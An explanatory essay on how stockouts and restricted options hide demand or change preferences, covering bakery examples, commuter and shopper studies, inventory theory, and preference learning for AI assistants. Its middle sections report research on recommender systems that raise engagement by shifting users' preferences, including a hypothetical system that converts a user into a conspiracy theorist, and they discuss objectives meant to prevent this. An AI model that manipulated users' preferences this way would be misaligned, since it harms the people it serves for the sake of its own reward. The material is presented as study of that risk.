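Suppose the rye arrives at noon for several months, and in that time ten of the 50 daily customers whose first choice was rye come to prefer white. Rye's weight falls from 2 to 1.6 and white's rises from 1 to 1.4, while the weight for buying nothing stays at 1.

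| | Rye | White | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late deliveries | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rye missing until noon, new preferences | 20 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| Rye back all day, new preferences | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Rye sales have dropped by 30 loaves a day. Customers would still buy 20 of those loaves if they were on the shelf, but they no longer want the other ten. If the baker blames only the supplier, she will order 50 loaves once deliveries improve and throw ten away. If she blames only taste, she will order 20, and 20 customers a day will go without the bread they want. Recent hourly stock records would lead her to the right figure of 40, but they would not show that the late deliveries had caused the change in taste.

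### How a shortage changes choices

A customer who has never tried white may discover during the shortage that it is good, and her purchases then change permanently. She has learned how white tastes, but her preferences may be the same as before, since she would have ranked it first all along if she had known.

A habit can form without new information. Another customer has known white bread all her life, but after a month of buying it every morning she picks it up without thinking. She might still say she likes rye better if asked, in which case only her behavior has changed. Or she may have come to like white bread more because she is used to it, which would be a change in preference.

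People can also lower their hopes. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when they change this way without the person choosing it, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with what one has. In his account, people typically think less of the option they can't have, rather than more of the one they can. A customer with adaptive preferences would give rye a lower weight, while white's weight stayed the same.

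Finally, someone may limit the options on purpose. If white bread earned the baker more than rye, she could let the rye run out in the hope that customers would get used to white. Because this works through learning, habit or lowered hopes, the customers' purchases could look the same as after an accidental shortage. Evidence of intent has to come from the seller's side, as it did with the cigarette vending machines that ran short of low-margin brands.

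### The restoration test

The baker can put the rye back on the shelf all day and see who returns to it. If sales recover to 40 loaves instead of 50, she knows the shortage had hidden at least some demand. The missing ten are harder to explain. Some customers may have stopped looking for rye and not know it is back, which is an observation failure. Others may know but keep buying white out of habit, and others may now prefer white.

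She can narrow this down by telling every customer that rye is available again. If she also asks each of them "rye or white?" at the counter, people who were buying white automatically have to think about the choice. She can look separately at customers who often bought white before the shortage. They had little to learn about white bread, so if they also stay with it, learning is probably not the reason.

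A full recovery in sales can mislead her too. Elster thought adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return, whereas people keep what they have learned. A customer who talked herself out of wanting rye might want it again as soon as she sees it on the shelf. Her preference would have changed twice, but sales would be the same after the shortage as before it.

The test also needs a comparison group, because prices or the season may have changed in the meantime. The baker could use a second shop where the rye was never late.

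### Commuters after a strike

A London Underground strike on February 5 and 6, 2014, provided a restoration test with a comparison group. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of it. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* to see whether people went back to their old routes when all the stations reopened.

They followed 18,113 commuters who had traveled in the morning rush hour on all 18 ordinary working days of a four-week period and on at least one strike day. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the one between the two stations where she most often entered and left the network before the strike. People made their usual journey about 84% of the time in that period. After the strike, this share fell by 5.7 percentage points more among commuters who had changed their journey during the strike than among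 those who had not.

Larcom and colleagues also looked at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten mornings before the strike. On February 14, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not. The researchers based their estimate that about one in 20 kept a new route on this difference.

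That comparison may overstate the effect, because people who changed route during the strike may be more inclined to change routes anyway. Larcom and colleagues also compared people by whether their usual station had closed, which commuters had no control over, and found a gap of 2.6 points. They consider this too low, since it misses people who had to reroute because a connecting station had closed. February 14 was only the sixth working day after the strike, so the data can't show how many people kept their new routes for months.

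Learning explains the switch better than habit does. Two days is a short time to form a habit, and many commuters alternated between old and new routes before settling on one. The effect was generally larger in areas where people had more to discover because the Underground map distorts distances more. The map doesn't make it obvious, for example, that Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations are only 260 meters apart. Travel times also fell by about 1% more, or around 20 seconds per trip, for people who had changed route during the strike.

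These commuters probably wanted a quick and pleasant journey both before and after the strike. A planner who assumed they preferred their old routes would have been wrong about the ones who switched, because those commuters hadn't known about a better route. For them, losing options for two days made the later record a better guide to what they wanted.

### Shoppers after a substitution

In *Steering Consumers’ Learning*, Zeyveld (2024) studied a similar effect at a supermarket chain where people order groceries online and collect them by car. If a product has sold out, a worker picks a substitute, which the customer accepts or rejects on arrival. A customer who usually buys one brand of granola bars may therefore take home another brand for the first time.

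Zeyveld looked at shoppers who were offered a substitute from a brand they had never bought. He matched each one with the last shopper who ordered the same product from the same store on the same day, had also never bought the substitute's brand, and collected the order before the product ran out. The table shows how often they chose the substitute's brand in later purchases in the category.

| Product | Matched cases | Offered the substitute | Got what they ordered |
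|---|---|---|---|
| Flavored milk | 165 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Frozen french fries | 125 | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Granola bars | 60 | 5.2% | 2.6% |

The first group includes people who rejected the substitute. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because people who accept an unfamiliar brand probably expect to like it more than those who reject it.

The doubling for granola bars rests on only 60 cases, and shoppers differ a great deal. If the substitution had no effect and the two groups were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The evidence for the other two products is weaker. All three differences are in the same direction, which is consistent with learning but does not establish it.

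Another possible explanation was that the store's app added accepted substitutes to a "buy it again" list. Zeyveld therefore repeated the comparison using only later purchases made in the store, where the list should not matter. Shoppers who had been offered the substitute still bought its brand more often.

A store could use such substitutions to steer people toward brands that earn it more. In the 2024 draft, Zeyveld's simulations suggested that steering could be profitable for granola bars but would bring in little for milk or fries. A later version, Zeyveld (2025), in *Essays in Empirical Industrial Organization*, drops granola bars, adds apple sauce and ice cream, and concludes that steering would not be profitable. Shoppers are reluctant to accept unfamiliar brands, and those who do accept them learn too little to change their later purchases much.

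### Past choices or lasting tastes

People tend to buy what they bought last time. Buying a product may make people more likely to buy it again, for instance through habit, or people may have different tastes that last. Economists call the causal effect structural state dependence. They call repetition that comes only from lasting tastes spurious state dependence.

At two hypothetical bakeries, every customer buys either rye or white on each visit. At the first, half the customers choose rye on 80% of visits and the other half on 20%, whatever they bought before. At the second, all customers are alike, and each has a 68% chance of repeating her last purchase. In both, someone who buys rye today has a 68% chance of buying it on her next visit. If rye is sold out on that next visit, she has to take white. The table shows her chance of buying rye on the visit after that.

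| Chance of buying rye two visits later | Lasting tastes | Effect of past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rye in stock throughout | 68% | 56% |
| Rye sold out on the visit between | 68% | 32% |

The stockout doesn't affect her later choice at the first bakery, but at the second it lowers the chance that she will return to rye from 56% to 32%.

Without a stockout, even a long record may not be enough. The 68% and 56% in the top row differ, but people whose tastes drift could also produce a falling figure. An analyst who allows tastes to vary freely between people and over time can't rule out, from choices alone, that past purchases have no effect. Economists therefore usually assume some shape for the distribution of tastes, and rely on discounts that lead people to try another brand for reasons unrelated to taste.

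*Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) uses hurricanes instead. People stock up on bottled water before a storm, and shoppers who find their usual brand gone have to buy another. Levine and Seiler compared 15,838 cases of households affected by 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017 with twice as many unaffected ones. They note in VoxEU that if everyone forced to switch brands stayed with the new one, loyalty would come only from past purchases.

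Levine and Seiler found that households became less likely to buy their earlier brands around the time of a hurricane, but returned to their previous pattern immediately afterward. Their estimate of the effect of past purchases was precise and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then fitted a standard choice model to bottled water purchases, relying on price changes, and found a positive effect. The model implied that a stockout would have a lasting impact far outside the range their hurricane data allowed. They suspect that discounts often come with other promotions, such as better shelf placement, that continue to affect sales after the price goes back up.

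Levine and Seiler inferred stockouts from the surge in demand and the brand switching that followed, rather than observing empty shelves directly. Consumers also have little to learn about bottled water, and most households had to switch for only one purchase, so the result is weak evidence about longer shortages. Levine and Seiler describe a study by Figueroa and colleagues (2021) of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and left them out of stock for several weeks. Those brands had lower market shares afterward, and smaller brands gained. Figueroa and colleagues interpret this as a change in how much people valued the brands, but smaller brands might also have kept some of the shelf space they gained during the shortage.

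### When a recommender causes the shift

A recommender limits what people see every day and adjusts those limits to their responses. The user's own preferences may change, which is different from drift that exists only in their recorded profile.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyzed a recommender that treats preferences as fixed while users gradually come to like what it recommends. The more the system recommended items it already expected to do well instead of trying others, the more it could polarize users. This mathematical result depends on the assumption that recommendations draw people's preferences toward the recommended items.

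Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such shifts before a company puts a new recommender into use. Their method starts with logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose:

1. Train a model to infer, from everything a user has seen and chosen so far, what her preferences will be at the next step. Developers can't observe preferences, so they judge the model by how well its estimates, put through a logit formula, predict her next choice from the items on the screen.
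2. Let the new recommender pick a list of items for a simulated user, and use the model to simulate her choice.
3. Add that list and choice to her history, estimate her preferences again, and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with a benchmark, such as her preferences at the start or those she would have developed if the items had been random.

To measure the difference, let $x_t$ be the item she chooses at step $t$ under the new recommender, described as a list of features. Let $u_t$ be how much she values each feature by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ how much she would value it under the benchmark. The measure is

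$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Each product gives an item's value under one set of preferences. A large gap $D$ means that the user values what she is watching mainly because the recommender changed what she likes. Developers can train a recommender both to hold people's attention and to keep $D$ small.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how the items users chose over ten steps scored under three sets of preferences.

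| What the recommender maximizes | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the highest engagement by moving users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but greatly improved the other two scores.

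These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company would have. When Carroll and colleagues used preferences estimated from the logs, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the one that maximized long-term engagement. But the estimates overstated the latter's total across the three scores, putting it at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but not how much real recommenders change people's preferences, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which changing preferences would benefit the recommender. The method also needs a correct formula for how people choose from what is on the screen. If users overlook items, or find much of what they read outside the recommendations, the model could misclassify these observation failures as preference shifts. The benchmark is debatable too, because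 a feed of random items would also influence people.

### Which preferences should count

Even a perfect estimate of how preferences will change does not settle which of them a system should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. The usual model of decisions over time, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set $\Theta$ of states of mind the person could be in:

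$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$ and state of mind $\theta'$, so the system's actions can change how the person judges its later actions. The definition does not specify which reward function to use to score each step.

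In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and he rates the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, $H$ showings are worth

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2),$$

compared with zero for leaving him alone. From three steps on, the best policy is to convert him.

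Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest, it will convert him back, even though he no longer wants that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, although he rates every step of that life at −10.

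Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing people so they are easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person starts with | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable later |
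| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | By the next step only | Can still reward influence, such as clickbait |
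| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible state of mind rates at least as high as inaction, and among these only ones that no other improves on for one state of mind without being worse for another | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each objective either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only doing nothing, because in one of his two states of mind he would object to any other policy.

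We can't tell from the rewards alone whether a change is good. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise, he might also dread the first session and enjoy every later one. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make this general point when they argue that the right objective can depend on facts the formal model leaves out.

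Carroll and colleagues' examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

### Whether to serve a preference formed under restriction

One view is that current preferences should count because the person who holds them has to live with the result. A commuter who found a better route during the strike has no reason to go back, and a planner who insisted on her old route would not be helping her. The philosopher Donald Bruckner extends this argument to adaptive preferences (*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, 2009). He argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and he distinguishes these from the rest by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

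Others give such preferences less weight. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live in lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well off they are. Asking whether people endorse their preferences doesn't fully answer this concern, because a restriction can also affect what they endorse. Bob, for example, would presumably approve of his new beliefs once converted.

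An earlier preference can also deserve weight even if nobody manipulated the person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. Ordering it would defeat the purpose of her first request, but refusing would let that request override her current one.

A third approach is to consider how the preference arose. A customer who prefers white bread after giving it a fair trial has a better reason than one who prefers it out of resignation. A preference produced by influence she would have objected to in advance is more suspect than either. This approach fits many people's judgments, but it requires a history of how the preference formed, which sales records usually lack.

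The baker can easily settle part of the disagreement by stocking both loaves and letting customers choose. She should also sell white bread to the ten people who now prefer it, however they came to prefer it. But she can't use their satisfaction to show that the late deliveries did no harm, because those deliveries produced the preferences by which the customers now judge them.

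## Deciding when the record cannot settle the question

Some records fit both a change in preference and an observation failure, and the baker may have no way to recover what is missing. She still has to decide how much rye to order. She can work out every explanation her record allows, then see how much the decision depends on which one is true.

### Reporting every explanation that fits

Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst reports the whole range of values that fit the data and the assumptions she can defend, instead of adding assumptions until only one estimate is left. Molinari describes the usual procedure, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski. The analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how each changes the range. A reader who doubts an assumption can use the range reported before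 it was added.

In the bakery's daily totals, 25 customers buy rye, 37.5 buy white and 37.5 buy nothing. Before sales fell, rye had a weight of 2.

| What the baker assumes | Rye's weight now | Customers a day who would buy rye if it were always in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about when rye was missing | 2/3 or more | 25 or more |
| Missing for at most half the day | 2/3 to 2 | 25 to 50 |
| Missing for at most a quarter of the day | 2/3 to 1 | 25 to 33 |
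| Never missing | 2/3 | 25 |

If rye was missing for at most a quarter of the day, its weight in the model has at least halved, so customers must like it less. If it could have been missing for half the day, their taste may not have changed.

Sensitivity analysis instead starts with assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, then relaxes the doubtful ones. The baker would start by assuming the rye was never missing, then work out how long it would have to be missing to explain the whole drop in sales, which is half the day. If delivery receipts show that the rye was never more than an hour late, she can conclude that taste has changed, even though she doesn't know by how much.

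### A log that hides most of the demand

*The Data Debt of Stockouts* gives an example in which even perfect knowledge of the log would not settle the decision. In bakery terms, suppose at most one customer a day wants a certain cake. On 20% of days the baker made one and nobody wanted it, and on another 20% she made one and sold it. On the other 60% she made none, so she doesn't know whether anyone wanted it on those days.

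On the days she can see, the odds of no demand are 1 to 1. The hidden days may be different, because she partly decided when to bake on hunches she never wrote down. The paper limits this difference with a factor $\Gamma$: the odds of no demand on hidden days can be at most $\Gamma$ times higher or lower than on visible days. Let $o_0$ and $o_1$ be the shares of days on which she saw no demand and saw a sale, and let $s$ be the hidden share. The share of all days without demand then lies between

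$$o_0+s\,\frac{o_0}{o_0+\Gamma o_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad o_0+s\,\frac{\Gamma o_0}{\Gamma o_0+o_1}.$$

With $\Gamma = 11$, between 1/12 and 11/12 of the hidden days had no demand, so they add 5 to 55 percentage points to the visible 20%, for a total of 25% to 75%.

Making the cake costs 0.30, having it left over costs another 0.20, and missing a sale costs 0.80.

| Days without demand | Average cost of baking | Average cost of not baking |
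|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The two ends of the range call for opposite decisions, and at either end the wrong one costs an extra 0.25 a day.

Ten more years of the same log would give more precise estimates of the 20%, 20% and 60%, but the range would stay wide because the log still wouldn't show what happened on the hidden days. The paper calls the resulting loss data debt. It is the smallest worst-case regret (extra cost compared with the best rule for the true demand) that any single rule chosen in advance can achieve when the analyst knows the log's frequencies exactly. Here it is 0.25, but it would be 0.10 with $\Gamma = 2$ and 0.30 with no limit on how much the hidden days may differ.

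More records reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. In one of the paper's simulations, going from 250 to 1,000 records lowered the average guaranteed upper limit on regret from 0.217 to 0.150. The actual worst-case regret of the chosen rules stayed at 0.077, so the extra records mostly improved the guarantee, not the decisions.

If the assumed factor is too small, more records can make the analysis worse. In another simulation, the true factor was 3 but the analyst assumed 1.5. With 100 records, the estimated range still covered the true demand 98.5% of the time, because it was wide enough to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 records, the range was narrower and covered the true demand only 25.4% of the time.

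### Justifying the factor

The log can't show which factor is right, but the baker can argue for one from how she decided when to bake. If she skipped the cake only when the oven failed, hidden days should resemble visible ones and the factor should be close to 1. If she followed the weather and the local events calendar, the factor could be much higher. To defend 11 as a limit, she has to consider how good her hunches could have been. At that limit, half of the days she baked had a customer, compared with one in twelve of the days she didn't.

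She can also test the factor with an audit. Each morning she writes down whether she would have baked the cake, and then a random draw picks some days on which she bakes it regardless. She writes her decision down before the draw so that she knows which audited days would otherwise have been hidden.

Suppose she audits 40 days on which she had planned not to bake, and nobody wants the cake on 30 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such days without demand is about 59% to 87%. If the shares in her old log are accurate, the share of all days without demand is between 55% and 72%. Not baking is better throughout that range, so she can decide without knowing the exact figure.

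She should use the interval directly instead of converting it back into a factor. Its upper end corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, but $\Gamma = 7$ would also allow odds of 1 to 7, which the audit has ruled out. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* found the same problem in a simulation with 1,600 audited observations. Using the observations directly proved in every run that the chosen rule was the best, whereas converting them to a factor still left a guaranteed limit on regret of about 0.4 on average. The proof saved no money in this case, because both methods had chosen the best rule before the audit.

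### Choosing an action

When several explanations remain, the baker can proceed in this order:

1. List the explanations that fit the record and the assumptions she can defend.
2. Find the best action under each explanation. If it is always the same action, take it.
3. If not, work out the most she could lose by each action, compared with the best action under the same explanation. Note the action with the smallest such loss.
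4. Compare that loss with the cost of evidence that could rule out some explanations. If the evidence is worth buying, get it and start again. Otherwise, take the action from step 3.

Step 2 is often enough to make the decision. If a missed cake sale cost 2.00 instead of 0.80, baking would be better at both ends of the range, and it would stay better until the factor exceeded 21. The baker could decide without knowing how many people want the cake, just as Bhattacharya and Martin could sometimes measure what a price rise costs people without knowing which options those people had noticed.

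Step 3 is the minimax regret rule, which often leads to a compromise. Suppose between 25 and 50 customers a day would buy rye, a missed sale costs $2, and an unsold loaf costs $1. If the baker orders 25 loaves, she could lose $50 a day in missed sales. If she orders 50, she could lose $25 a day on unsold bread. If she orders 42, she would lose at most $17 a day, and if only 25 people want rye, she would soon find out from the leftover loaves.

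Minimizing the worst-case cost instead of the worst-case regret can give a different answer. Baking the cake costs at most 0.45 and not baking costs at most 0.60, so minimizing the worst-case cost favors baking. Not baking costs 0.60 when demand is high, but even the best action would then cost 0.35. Regret leaves out this unavoidable cost, and the two actions have the same worst-case regret.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each explanation is. If the baker has good reason to think demand for the cake is probably low, she should use that information and not bake. The rule is most useful when she has no defensible way to assign probabilities.

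Caution can also lead to worse decisions. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* compared rules that allowed for hidden selection with rules that ignored it, using real grocery sales in which the researchers had hidden some of the demand. Allowing for hidden selection reduced average regret in 11 of 27 cost combinations, made no difference in 13 and increased regret in 3.

Checking one day at a time can also make a decision look safer than it is when goods keep overnight. In the same cake log, a factor of 3 puts the chance of a customer on any day between 35% and 65%. Suppose baking costs 0.70, a missed sale costs 1, and leftovers cost nothing. Baking for a single day is never worthwhile, because 0.70 is more than 0.65. If the cake keeps for two days, the chance of at least one customer is between 58% and 88%, so baking is worthwhile under some explanations and not under others. The better rule is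 to bake on the first day and not again, but it could still cost 0.12 more than the best choice. Following this rule at random 59% of the time, and not baking otherwise, would lower the worst-case average extra cost to 0.07.

### The value of deliberate overstocking

How much a shop gains by stocking extra to reveal hidden demand depends on what it knows already.

*On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes and Muharremoglu, 2013) studies a shop that orders perishable stock every day and does not know the distribution of demand at the start. When goods come in whole units and the shop sees only its sales, it must occasionally overstock, because if it stocks three loaves and sells them all, it cannot tell how often a fourth would have sold. The number of days it must overstock grows with the logarithm of the total number of days, so it only roughly doubles when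 the total rises from 100 to 10,000.

If she also records whether anyone asked for a loaf after the last one sold, she hardly needs to overstock. Besbes and Muharremoglu call this record "free experimentation" because she learns what a fourth loaf would have shown without paying to bake it. With this record, the total extra cost of not knowing demand stays below a fixed limit however long the shop operates, whereas it keeps growing if she records only sales. The record matters less for a shop that sells thousands of units a day, where one unit more or less makes little difference.

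Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, asked how much a shop would lose by never ordering extra stock to learn about demand. In their main calculations, the shop knows the general shape of demand but not its level, and updates its beliefs correctly after each sellout. When demand followed an exponential distribution, ordering only for today's profit cost at most 0.3% more than the best possible policy. Losses were larger only when the shop knew very little about the level of demand, demand varied little from day to day, and the best order for today would often sell out, all at once. Otherwise, the shop learned about as much from ordinary orders as from deliberate experiments. The cost of not seeing lost sales was always much larger than the gain from overstocking, so they suggest that better records of lost sales may be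 worth more than a better ordering formula.

Kumar and Mouchtaki found much larger benefits for a shop that has to set its stock from old records. When all the records come from days with limited stock, the product-limit estimate's worst-case regret stops improving after a few dozen records. With 50 records, replacing one of those days with a fully stocked day cuts the regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cuts it by about 61%. In another comparison, stocking 70% of the highest possible demand on 95 days and 100% on five days gave essentially the same guarantee as stocking 90% on all 100 days, with about a fifth less stock in total.

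The two results differ because the shops face different problems. Besbes and colleagues' shop knows the shape of demand and can raise its order after a sellout, so it would eventually observe most of the demand it needs to. Kumar and Mouchtaki judge a rule by the worst possible demand distribution and assume that the old stock levels were never high enough to reveal the actual one. Deliberate overstocking therefore helps most when normal business would never reveal the missing demand. The baker should choose the days for overstocking at random, so that they are typical of the rest.

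Other work also suggests that a shop gains little from overstocking if it keeps adjusting its orders. *On the Hardness of Learning from Censored and Nonstationary Demand* concludes that overstocking to learn has negligible benefit and that censoring does negligible harm, at least as measured by regret. *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand* (2026) develops a method that lets online sellers learn from sales and leftover stock during regular operations, without stocking enough to reveal all demand.

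All of these studies measure how well a shop orders stock. A baker may need more evidence to tell whether her customers' preferences have changed than to choose the right number of loaves.

### Comparing other kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it reveals | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra stock on random days | Demand above the usual stock | Unsold goods | People who don't notice the product |
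| Time of each sale | How early a product sold out | Almost nothing with a modern till | Later customers with different tastes |
| Unmet requests and failed searches | Demand for missing products | Staff time or software | People who leave without asking |
| Randomized exposure | Interest among people the system would have passed over | Less relevant recommendations | Items that people saw but didn't notice |
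| Asking people | Views on options that aren't on sale | People's time | Differences between words and actions |

The baker should usually start with evidence she can collect without changing what she offers customers. *Demand Estimation and Ordering Under Censoring* (Jain, Rudi and Wang, 2015) proposes learning from the times of sales. If her six loaves sell out by nine in the morning, unmet demand is probably higher than if the last one sells just before closing.

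Recording unmet requests is nearly as easy. Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest putting up signs that invite customers to ask for products they can't find, and having staff note when someone accepts a substitute. A website can count searches for a product that has sold out. These counts are better for detecting hidden demand than for measuring it, because they miss people who give up silently and count someone who asks three times as three people unless the shop can recognize repeat requests.

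### Who bears the cost of an experiment

When the baker overstocks, she pays for the unsold bread, and customers have more to choose from. When she takes rye off the shelf to see who switches to white, the burden falls on the people who came for rye. Recommender experiments also place much of the burden on users, who get less relevant recommendations and can't decline them if nobody tells them about the experiment, as with Kuaishou's random videos.

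Withholding bread or short videos to see what people choose instead does little harm to each person, but a pharmacy that did this with a medicine could do serious harm. When the stakes are that high, experimenters should add options rather than remove them, for instance by putting a missing product back on the shelf. Removing options also has a scientific drawback, since a long enough shortage can itself change what people prefer.

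A company can tell people that some of the items they see vary at random, without saying which. This gives them a chance to object and probably affects their behavior less than labeling each item would. The company can also limit the harm by running no more tests than the decision requires, but it should fix the number in advance or plan when it will check the results. The guarantees in *The Data Debt of Stockouts* assume a fixed sample size, so they don't hold if an analyst keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they seem good enough.

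### The limits of asking people

A survey can cover options that customers have never been offered, but customers can say they would buy something without having to buy it. Suppose 60 of 100 customers say they would buy rye every day if it were always available. To check how reliable these answers are, the baker can ask the same question about a product whose sales she knows. If 50 say they would buy white every day and only 25 do when both loaves are in stock, the answers overstate demand for white by a factor of two. Halving the figure for rye gives an estimate of 30, which is accurate only if customers exaggerate by the same factor for both loaves.

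She also hears only from people who still come in, not from those who left because the rye was always late, so the survey can have the same hidden selection as the sales log. A customer who has talked herself out of wanting rye may sincerely say she doesn't want it. And when a survey and a sales record disagree, as stated wishes and engagement did on Twitter, either could be wrong.

Questions about recent events are easier to answer than questions about what people would do. A customer asked "Did you look for rye this morning?" only has to remember, and the answers help separate customers who wanted rye and found none from those who no longer look for it. A rough answer can also be enough when the decision depends on a threshold. To decide about the cake, the baker only needs to know whether someone wants it on more than half of all days.

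## What this means for training AI on human preferences

A company that trains an AI assistant on people's choices between two answers avoids much of the baker's trouble, because it picks both answers and keeps copies. But evaluators can still choose between the wrong answers or misjudge the ones they see. Users can also stop making the requests that the company draws its questions from.

### Learning from comparisons

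The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages:

1. The company trains a language model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. The company trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with.

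The second stage normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option version of the logit model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B},\qquad w=e^{r}.$$

The formula has no option for rejecting both answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it assumes the same formula.

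Under the logit model, a missing third answer does not bias the comparison of the other two. If three answers have weights of 3, 1 and 6, people choose the first answer three times as often as the second, whether or not they also see the third.

People may not follow the logit model, though. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge a half-finished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the language model could have done instead. If so, an answer they were never shown can still affect their choice.

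### What a third answer can reveal

Pairwise comparisons also don't show how one person's preferences are related. Suppose an assistant can give two brief answers and a long one, and every pair splits the evaluators evenly. Half of them might prefer both brief answers to the long one, while the other half prefer the long one to both. Or their preferences for the three answers might be unrelated. Asking people to pick the best of the three distinguishes these cases.

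| | Tastes for the brief answers go together | Tastes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Any two answers compared | 50% each | 50% each |
| Best of three: long answer | 50% | 33% |
| Best of three: each brief answer | 25% | 33% |

The difference matters for personalization. In the first case, someone who picks one brief answer over the long one will also pick the other brief answer over it, but in the second they will do so only two times in three.

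Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that this limit is general. They assume that the values people place on the answers follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation then fit any set of pairwise results. Best-of-three choices determine both the average values and the correlations, apart from a shift and a scale that don't affect choices.

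Correlated tastes can also make a missing answer look like a preference change. In the first case above, suppose the model stops giving one of the brief answers. The other brief answer rises from 25% to 50% of choices, while the long one stays at 50%. Logit models fitted before and after would then give the remaining brief answer twice its earlier weight relative to the long one, even if the company had recorded every option correctly.

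### Good answers the model never gave

Comparisons provide little evidence about answers that nobody compared. Suppose people who ask for a spreadsheet formula would most like the formula alone, but the model nearly always adds a long explanation. Evaluators then mostly compare one long answer with another, and the reward model has to predict how much they would like the short answer from those comparisons.

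Training can make a rare answer common if the reward model scores it correctly. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the best model after the third stage:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of giving answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. If the short answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, it scores 2 points higher than the essay, and $\lambda=1$, one round of training raises its probability to 0.7%. If each round starts from the model that the previous one produced, the probability reaches 75% after four rounds.

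But a set of 1,000 comparisons would include the short answer only about twice on average, and about one set in seven would not include it at all. If the reward model, with no data on the short answer, scores it no higher than the essay, the short answer's probability stays at 0.1%. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

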